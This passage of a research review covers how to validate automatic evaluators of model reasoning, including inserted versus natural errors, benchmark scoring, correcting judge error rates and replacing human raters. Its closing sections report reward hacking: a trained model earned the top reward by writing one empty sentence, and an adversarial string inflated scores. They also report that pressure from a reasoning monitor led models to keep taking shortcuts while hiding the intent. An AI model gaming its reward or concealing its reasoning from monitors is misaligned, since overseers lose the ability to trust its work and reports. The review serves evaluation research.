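The comparison favours ROSCOE, because each of its values is the best of many scores. GPT-4, with a plain prompt and no special training, still did better on three of the four datasets. The improvement from the new prompts was also fairly robust to rewording. Across six wordings of the full prompt, D averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

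Much of the gain on GSM8K may come from checking the final answer. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 tended to rate solutions with wrong answers too highly, and the full prompt greatly reduced this tendency. A judge that first solves the problem has something close to an answer key, and on GSM8K the experts also rated solutions with wrong answers much lower. He and colleagues also note that GPT-4 may have seen some of these public datasets in training. These points don't strengthen the case for ROSCOE, but they are reasons to test a judge on new problems and to report results separately for right and wrong answers.

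After 2023, a new metric needed to beat a strong judge or offer another advantage, such as lower cost. Nandi and colleagues used a small judge, so MarODE's lead over it is little evidence that MarODE would beat a strong one.

### Do inserted errors stand in for natural ones?

Withheld families are still artificial, so researchers need separate evidence on whether results on inserted errors carry over to natural ones.

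McAleese and colleagues had both inserted and natural bugs. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code, mostly on bugs that contractors inserted. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing LLM critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The natural bugs came from ordinary ChatGPT answers that a human rater had marked down for a clear fault. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

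Raters preferred model-written criticism to human criticism more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs and 63% on the natural ones. The natural bugs were easier for the human critics, which left the models less room to do better, so the gap does not necessarily show a failure to transfer. A fairer comparison is with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training on ordinary data. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs than this model did and raised fewer false alarms. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds, according to an automatic assessment.

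Inserted errors were therefore useful for training, at least in this case. The natural bugs had their own limitation as a test set, because a person had already caught every one of them. The set therefore contained none of the natural bugs that people overlook, which are the ones a critic would be most valuable for catching.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a much larger gap. They trained small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training traces contained inserted errors, each followed by a sentence marking it as a mistake and then by the correct step. They then cut traces off directly after an error and checked whether the model's next step marked it as a mistake. The natural errors came from a twin model trained the same way but without the inserted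 errors.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Wu and colleagues tested whether the inserted multiplication errors were unrealistic, which could explain the fall in recognition. They took 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 inserted errors for the same step. At least 95% of the natural errors exactly matched an inserted one. Gemma's recognition fell from 83% to 20% even though 99% of its natural errors had an exact match. They did not report this check for Sudoku, where recognition fell most, so unrealistic errors could be part of the reason there.

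If the errors matched, the difference probably comes from where they occurred. The program placed errors at random, whereas a model makes natural errors at steps that are hard for it. A model that has just got a sum wrong is likely to get it wrong again when it checks. Consistent with this, models that recognised an error but failed to correct it almost always repeated the original wrong step.

This test had models check work like their own, so the fall may be smaller for a separate evaluator that doesn't share their weaknesses. But many LLM judges do share them, because they come from the same model family or learned from similar data. Besides making planted errors look natural, a validation therefore needs to include errors at the steps where models go wrong, and the simplest way to get those is to collect them from model outputs.

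Results from *SAFE* (2026) suggest that training on a mixture of inserted errors and hard cases, chosen by analysing failures, can help. SAFE uses a verifier to check each step while a model answers questions that combine facts from several documents. Adding the hard cases to the inserted errors improved performance by 2.9 percentage points on average, and by 4.2 points on the hardest dataset. These gains are moderate, and some of them may come from having more training data.

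Researchers can also use natural errors to decide which errors to insert. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that look for security flaws in software, first checks that its categories of error occur in real model reasoning. It then measures how well a judge detects inserted errors from those categories, and finally applies the judge to real traces. Inserting errors gives exact labels, and checking the categories first reduces the risk of testing the judge on errors that models don't make.

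### The same problem in summarisation

Researchers who check summaries for false statements had the same experience several years earlier. In 2019 Kryściński, McCann and colleagues presented FactCC, a classifier trained to tell false sentences from true ones, in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They made its training data by taking sentences from news articles and altering many of them with rules, such as swapping a name or number or adding a "not". This produced a large training set without human labels, much as ROSCOE's rules did later for reasoning.

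*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) introduced FRANK, a benchmark of natural errors. People labelled the kinds of error in summaries by real systems, so researchers could test each metric on each kind. The metrics, including FactCC, agreed only weakly with people overall and had different strengths and weaknesses. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) reported that simple artificial errors did not reflect the errors in XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries that reword their sources heavily. It also found that even a small amount of human-labelled data improved detection a lot.

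Later work showed that carefully made artificial training data can succeed. For *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett had GPT-4 build difficult examples in a structured way, such as claims that need several sentences of the source to support them. A small model trained on these examples matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of human-labelled datasets, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Artificial errors had become good enough for training, but the researchers still needed the natural errors in that collection to show that the model worked.

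Shortcuts are still a problem in this field. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorizes the mistakes of a verifier with 1 billion parameters. In one of the main categories, the verifier accepts an unsupported claim because the claim shares words with the document. A test set for reasoning evaluators could test for the same shortcut by including false steps that reuse the problem's wording.

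### Benchmarks of constructed and natural errors

Two benchmarks for evaluators that score steps differ in a similar way. *PRMBench* (2025) contains constructed errors based on PRM800K, a set of model-written mathematics solutions with human labels for each step. The errors cover nine classes, such as contradictions between steps and missing prerequisites. ProcessBench contains natural errors that experts located in model-written solutions.

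PRMBench's errors are constructed, so they can cover every class evenly and reveal a weakness on errors that are rare in practice. ProcessBench has errors in their natural proportions, at the places where models made them. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may fail in other ways. An evaluator that does well on PRMBench and badly on ProcessBench may have learned what constructed errors look like. The opposite result could mean that an evaluator detects common errors well and rare ones badly.

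Both benchmarks need a score that does not reward an evaluator for always giving the same verdict. ProcessBench measures accuracy separately on solutions with an error and on fully correct solutions. The evaluator must find the earliest wrong step in the first group and report no error in the second. The score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies a and b, 2ab / (a + b). An evaluator that never reports an error gets 100% on the correct solutions and 0% on the others, so its score is 0. With accuracies of 90% and 50%, the score is 64%, lower than the plain average of 70%.

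Training data can also leak into these tests. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison, because PRMBench comes from the same dataset. This is the right precaution, but it rules out many evaluators, since PRM800K is a popular training set.

### Does skill at one criterion carry over to another?

An unfamiliar error may also fall under a criterion that the metric's developers never tested. Lee and Hockenmaier investigated this by collecting published results for evaluators that researchers had tested on two criteria.

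The tests of groundedness and validity used REVEAL, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. Evaluators that did well on one criterion did not reliably do well on the other. An entailment model judged groundedness accurately but scored more than ten percentage points below LLM judges on validity. ROSCOE, ReCEval and MarODE all rely partly on entailment models, so a good result on groundedness would be weak evidence that they can judge validity.

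For validity and coherence, Lee and Hockenmaier compared two of PRMBench's error classes, contradictions between steps and missing prerequisites. Evaluators that scored higher on one class tended to score higher on the other, and Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that the ability very likely transfers between the two criteria. But the errors in both classes came from the same source and construction process, so the evaluators may instead be detecting signs of construction, which would help them on both. Testing them on natural errors would help decide between these explanations.

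To see how validity relates to utility, they compared results on ProcessBench with success at picking, from several solutions, one that reaches the correct answer. This relationship was weaker than the one between validity and coherence. Process reward models trained to predict the final answer were clearly worse at finding wrong steps than models trained on step labels, even when both started from the same base model. Filtering the training data by both kinds of score produced a strong evaluator, so the two kinds of label seem complementary.

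These comparisons are correlations across a limited number of evaluators, and stronger models tend to do better at everything, so two criteria can correlate highly without any special link between them. The weak correlations are more informative because they appeared despite that tendency. Someone who needs a metric for validity should test it on validity errors, however well it does on other criteria.

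### The same problems, different writers

An evaluator can also fail when the problems stay the same and the writer changes. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RealMath-Eval* with 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems, on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. They transcribed the handwritten answers, corrected the transcriptions and translated them into English. Experts scored every answer with a rubric that awards points for each stage of the solution.

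For comparison, the researchers had language models, most of them small, write 224 solutions to the same problems in the role of a student. Experts graded these in the same way. The errors were the models' own, so the comparison is between two kinds of natural error. The two sets had broadly similar spreads of high and low scores. Four LLM judges then scored both sets, with the reference solution and rubric in the prompt.

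| Judge | Exact score, model-written | Exact score, students | Off by 2 or more points, model-written | Off by 2 or more points, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on the students' work, and Gemini 3 Pro's share of large mistakes more than doubled. Disagreement among human graders cannot explain this, because when a second expert regraded 50 of the students' answers, 82% of the scores were identical and the rest differed by one point. Newer judges may do better, but someone who had validated Gemini 3 Pro only on model-written solutions would have badly overestimated how well it grades students.

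Mao and colleagues suggest that the judges struggle because students' reasoning is less predictable to a language model. For each step in which a solution lost points, they had a small model, Qwen3-8B, predict what came next, and they recorded the highest next-token probability it gave to any token in the actual next step. This probability averaged 0.33 for model-written errors and 0.11 for students' errors. Two other small models gave similar gaps. The model-written errors also formed tighter clusters in an embedding space, as if models kept making the same few mistakes.

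The two groups do differ in predictability, but the evidence that this causes the judges' mistakes is weak. The researchers compare the groups as wholes and do not show that judges do worse on the less predictable answers within a group. Some of the clustering is also expected, because several of the models wrote two or three solutions to each problem. When a language model rewrote the students' steps in a standard textbook style, predictability fell further, from 0.11 to 0.06. Tidier wording should, if anything, be more predictable, so the measure may reflect something other than unusual logic.

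Leniency explains at least part of the failure. The researchers examined 64 answers on which Gemini was off by two or more points. In many of them, Gemini gave credit against the rubric for omitted steps, incomplete proofs, or work built on a mistake. One student simplified a function incorrectly and used the result from then on. Gemini identified the error but still awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. Another student skipped most of the required working but found the correct area of a triangle, and received 14 points from Gemini and 9 from the expert.

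The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told judges to award partial credit and to reward correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better. The same prompt probably had less effect on the grading of model-written solutions, because the researchers had instructed those models to show all necessary calculations, which left fewer gaps for a generous judge to fill than students leave under exam conditions. Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. An extra checking stage raised the share of large mistakes from 28.7% to 34.8%, and with two graded examples from the same problem, Gemini and Qwen still gave the exact score less than 40% of the time.

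With only 14 problems, the size of the gap is uncertain, and it may differ in other subjects. The finding also concerns human writers, whereas most reasoning evaluators score models. But these evaluators also face a new writer whenever developers release a new model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews 58 studies of verifiers that reward models during training, concludes that a verifier's errors shift as the model it scores improves, and recommends measuring the verifier on that model's own outputs. An evaluator validated on traces from older models therefore needs at least to be tested on a new sample from the model it will now score, with the errors labeled by experts.

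## Deciding what a validated evaluator may be used for

An evaluator can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another, so researchers need to know how people will use its scores before deciding what evidence to collect. The table covers five common uses.

| Use | Statistic | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Rank correlation between models' average scores and average expert ratings, with an interval for each difference between two models | Traces by every model on the same problems |
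| Picking the best of several traces | Improvement in expert rating over a random pick | Several natural traces per problem, as many as in real use |
| Flagging single flawed traces | Share of flawed traces caught and share of flags that are right, at a fixed cutoff | A random sample of the traces to be checked |
| Estimating how common flaws are | Flag rate corrected for the judge's mistakes, with an interval | The same, with natural errors labelled by experts |
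| Training reward | Expert ratings before, during and after training | New traces by the model in training |

### Ranking, picking and flagging

Ranking models is the use that best tolerates an evaluator's errors, because random errors average out over many traces. Suppose that 20% of model X's traces are flawed and 30% of model Y's, and that a metric orders only 64.5% of pairs of sound and flawed traces correctly (a Somers' D of 0.29). If the scores of sound and flawed traces are normally distributed with equal spread, the metric ranks X first only about 64% of the time with 100 traces per model, but more than 99% of the time with 5,000.

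Averaging doesn't help if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose 20% of each model's traces are flawed, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If it catches 80% of X's flaws but only 50% of Y's, it flags 24% of X's traces and 18% of Y's, so Y looks better even though both models are equally flawed. Researchers therefore need expert labels for each model. Even then, the comparison may be inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects the rates separately in two experimental conditions and accounts for uncertainty about the scorer's mistakes. The interval for the difference then includes zero. In another of the paper's comparisons, changing seven of 600 labels would erase the difference.

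A metric used to pick the best of several traces has to rank a good trace first, but the order of the rest doesn't matter. Researchers can compare the expert rating of the chosen trace with the ratings of a random pick and of the best trace available. If random picks average 3.4 out of 5, the metric's picks 4.2 and the best traces 4.6, the metric achieves two thirds of the possible gain over random picking.

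Flagging single traces is more demanding, because each mistake affects somebody's work. The share of flags that are right also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a judge catches 80% of flawed traces and clears 90% of sound ones. In a perturbation test where half the traces are damaged, 89% of its flags are right. If only 2% of real traces are flawed, 14% of its flags are right. Somers' D can't be used to estimate this share, because it doesn't depend on the cutoff or on how common flaws are.

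### Estimating how common flaws are

Someone who wants to know what share of a model's traces are flawed can't simply report the share that a judge flags. Some flags are false alarms, and some flawed traces get through. Let θ be the true share of flawed traces, *s* the share of flawed traces that the judge catches (its sensitivity), and *c* the share of sound traces that it clears (its specificity). The expected share of flagged traces is

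p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. If the judge above flags 30% of traces, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%. The correction is small here because missed flaws and false alarms almost cancel, but if the judge flagged 12%, the corrected rate would be about 3%.

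The formula's estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Suppose researchers measure a sensitivity of 95% on planted errors, which are easier to catch, but the judge catches only 80% of natural errors. Their estimate is 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24%, which is too low by almost a fifth. They may also overestimate specificity, because the intact traces in a perturbation test are often tidy reference solutions, and the judge may wrongly flag more of a model's clumsy but sound traces. The table shows the estimates when the true sensitivity is 80% and the true specificity is 90%.

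| Error rates used in the formula | Estimate if 29% are flawed | Estimate if 2% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% (correct) | 29% | 2% |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% | 24% | 1.6% |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 97% | 29% | 9% |

In the last row, the two mistakes happen to cancel when flaws are common, but they more than quadruple the estimate when flaws are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false positives dominate the error when the content being counted is rare. It also warns that error rates from a convenient validation set can make the correction wrong if the judge does worse on some kinds of item than on others.

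The estimate also needs an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. With 1,000 scored traces, and with sensitivity and specificity each measured on 100 expert-labelled traces, the 95% interval around 29% is about ±8 percentage points. Treating the error rates as known would give a misleading ±4. Scoring 10,000 traces instead of 1,000 narrows the interval only to ±7, whereas adding 300 expert-labelled sound traces narrows it to ±6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing expert labels between sound and flawed traces to minimize the interval's width.

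*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of the full procedure. Its judge decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for the two error rates, and applied the formula, repeating all three steps 10,000 times. They acknowledge that this method assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

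*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is small. The denominator is zero for a judge that flags at random. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. If such a judge flags 10% of the agent's turns, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the exact error rates. That range is rough because it combines a sensitivity measured per kind of defect with a flag rate per turn. Using a judge's sensitivity to wrong reasoning steps to correct the share of whole traces it flags would be the same mistake. On another dataset, the transaction-agent judge flagged nothing, so no formula can recover the true rate from its flags.

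A safer method is available if experts can label a random sample of the traces in question. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers an estimator called PPI++:

θ = (experts' rate in the sample) + λ · (judge's flag rate overall − judge's flag rate in the sample)

Here λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. Suppose experts find flaws in 27% of the sample, and the judge flags 28% of the sample and 30% of all traces. With λ = 0.7, the estimate is 27% + 0.7 × 2% = 28.4%. A bad judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the judge's mistakes affect both flag rates equally on average. Perturbed traces can't replace the random sample, because the experimenters chose what share of them have flaws.

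### Replacing a human rater

Experts are expensive, so researchers often want to know whether a judge can take over from them. A correlation doesn't settle this, because there is no agreed value that is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

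1. Leave out one rater. For every item, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining raters, and how well the rater who was left out agrees with them.
2. Compute the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count in both shares.
3. Subtract an allowance ε from the rater's share, because people cost more than a judge. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced share.
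4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

For yes-or-no labels, agreement is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. For scores, agreement depends on how far the score is from theirs.

Suppose that an expert and the judge tie on 80 of 100 traces, the expert does better on 12 and the judge does better on 8. Ties count for both, so the expert's share is 0.92 and the judge's is 0.88. Calderon and colleagues used an ε of 0.2 for experts, which lowers the expert's share to 0.72, and the judge passes easily. With the 0.1 they used for crowd workers, the expert's share is 0.82, the judge's lead is not statistically significant, and the judge fails. A pass therefore means that the judge is not worse than a person by more than ε, so researchers should choose ε before they see the results.

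The test treats the raters' collective view as the truth, so a judge that catches an error all the experts missed loses credit. If the experts disagree a lot, the judge will probably fail however good it is, and rating indeterminacy can cause such disagreement even among careful experts.

Rare flaws are a more serious problem for reasoning traces. If five of 100 traces are flawed, a judge that labels every trace as sound ties with each of three perfect experts on 95 traces and loses on five. The difference of 0.05 is far below the ε of 0.2, so the judge passes against all three experts without finding a flaw. It would also pass with an ε of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version for imbalanced labels, which validations of reasoning evaluators will usually need.

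They tried the test on ten datasets, none of which concerned reasoning traces. With plain prompts, all six models from 2024 or earlier failed on two of the three datasets labelled by experts, but nearly all passed on several others. Results also varied within a dataset of skin-lesion images, where every model tested passed on aspects of colour but did poorly on shape. A judge of reasoning should therefore be tested separately on each criterion, such as validity and coherence.

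The data from Mei and colleagues, whose four experts each scored the same 100 traces, would suit this test well. Many projects instead divide the items among a larger pool of raters, and *AltRA-Test* (2026) is designed for those cases. It repeatedly draws several human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough, and language models passed in about half of the real setups.

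### When the two standards disagree

A metric's scores may respond well to perturbations and still disagree with expert ratings, as ROSCOE's Info-Chain scores did after training. MarODE's quality component showed the reverse pattern on two datasets. Each pattern has several possible causes, and a different test can check each cause.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Detects damage, disagrees with experts | The ratings are noisy | Have two experts rate some traces independently |
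| | The rated traces contain few of the errors that the metric detects | Add natural examples of those errors |
| | The experts rated a different quality | Ask them only about the metric's criterion |
| | The metric detects familiar operators or signs of editing | Try a held-out family and harmless edits |
| Agrees with experts, misses damage | The edits did little harm | Show people both versions without saying which is which |
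| | The edits harm something that the metric doesn't measure | Report each operator separately |
| | The scores are too coarse | Count ties, or have the judge compare pairs directly |
| | The metric tracks length, polish or the final answer | Compare traces that match on these |

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new data, such as counting ties and separating the operators. For Info-Chain, the most likely cause is training on the same rules that produced the test, so testing on the held-out family is the obvious next step. MarODE's quality component needs separate results for each operator because its two halves can respond to the same edit in opposite ways.

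When expert ratings and perturbation tests disagree about a metric and the cause is still unknown, the intended use should decide which result counts for more. A metric that disagrees with reliable experts is unsuitable for judging ordinary traces, however well it detects planted damage, though it may still serve as a filter for the particular errors it catches. A metric that agrees with experts but misses real damage can be good enough to rank similar models. It would make a bad training reward, because if it tracks polish, training could improve the polish without improving the reasoning.

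### Why validation lapses under optimisation

A validation sample contains traces chosen without regard to their scores. Optimisation favours high-scoring traces, including those that the metric overrates.

Suppose one trace in 1,000 has bad reasoning but contains a phrase that raises its score to the maximum. A random validation sample of 600 traces has a 55% chance of containing no such trace, and a single one would hardly affect the correlation. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 16 traces gets one of these bad traces 1.6% of the time, which may be tolerable. With 1,000 traces to pick from, this happens 63% of the time. Training can be worse still, because it makes whatever scored highly more frequent, so the model can start using the rare phrase routinely.

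Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured this with two families of process reward models, Skywork and Qwen. They began with perturbations. When they changed the numbers in a question but left the trace alone, the score fell by an average of 0.85 for the Qwen model and 0.45 for a Skywork model with 7 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording a trace lowered either score by only 0.01 or 0.02. On these two tests, Qwen's scores behave almost ideally. (Results for other edits are harder to interpret, because the text and the summary table disagree about which model reacts more to a mismatched question.)

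They then searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed traces. The string they found for a smaller Skywork model raised the model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight traces not used in the search. The same attack failed on Qwen.

Finally, they trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen scores a trace by its worst step, so a trace with no mathematics can score highly because it has no wrong steps. Although Qwen had done better on the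 changed numbers and had resisted the token attack, it was no safer as a reward.

Tiwari and colleagues also reworded the traces from the model trained with the Skywork reward. The average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training and fell to 0.472 after rewording, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The remaining 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero and rewording may preserve other superficial features.

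The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems because the trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters and might have failed to learn these problems under any reward. A parallel run that rewarded correct answers would show how much the model could improve. This doubt doesn't apply to the collapse under Qwen's reward, because a single empty sentence is plainly not a solution.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that learned to write critiques. Part of the model's reward measured how closely its critiques matched human ones. Late in training, this part rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell, because the model was repeating identical critiques. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first.

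Training a model against an evaluator can also hide the evidence that the evaluator needs. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the training reward helped when optimisation was light. With too much optimisation, models kept cheating but their written reasoning no longer revealed the intent to cheat.

Google has since measured this effect in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Mentions of shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) fell by 61% in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with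 the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the direct pressure caused the fall. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

If a monitor had caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, its sensitivity would have fallen from 89% at the start of this run to 64% at the end. Someone who still used 89% to correct the flag rate at the end would have underestimated the number of shortcuts by more than a quarter, and someone who looked only at the number of flags could have concluded that the model was improving.

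An evaluator can still serve as a reward if researchers keep validating it during training. At regular intervals, experts should label a random sample of the model's latest traces without seeing the evaluator's scores. Researchers can also track answer accuracy and the scores of a second evaluator that does not affect the reward. If the reward rises while these measures stay flat or fall, they should stop training and read the traces. Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial training run before anyone relies on a process reward model, and their Qwen result strongly supports this.

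### What a validation report should disclose

- The criterion, the intended use, and the smallest difference that would matter for it.
- Which models wrote the traces and when, which problems they worked on, and how the researchers chose the sample.
- The experts' qualifications and instructions, the number of experts per trace, their agreement before discussion, and their individual labels.
- Every perturbation operator, who or what carried it out, the share of edits that people confirmed as damaging, and the results for harmless edits.
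- Which operators and datasets influenced the metric's design, training or selection.
- The main statistic, chosen in advance, and the results for every dataset and error type, with counts, ties and confidence intervals.
- Results on the same traces for word count, step count and a strong current LLM judge.
- For any cutoff, the share of flawed traces caught and of sound traces cleared, with natural and planted errors kept apart.
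- Whether anyone has used the metric to select or train the models it scores, and the date of the last check on new traces.
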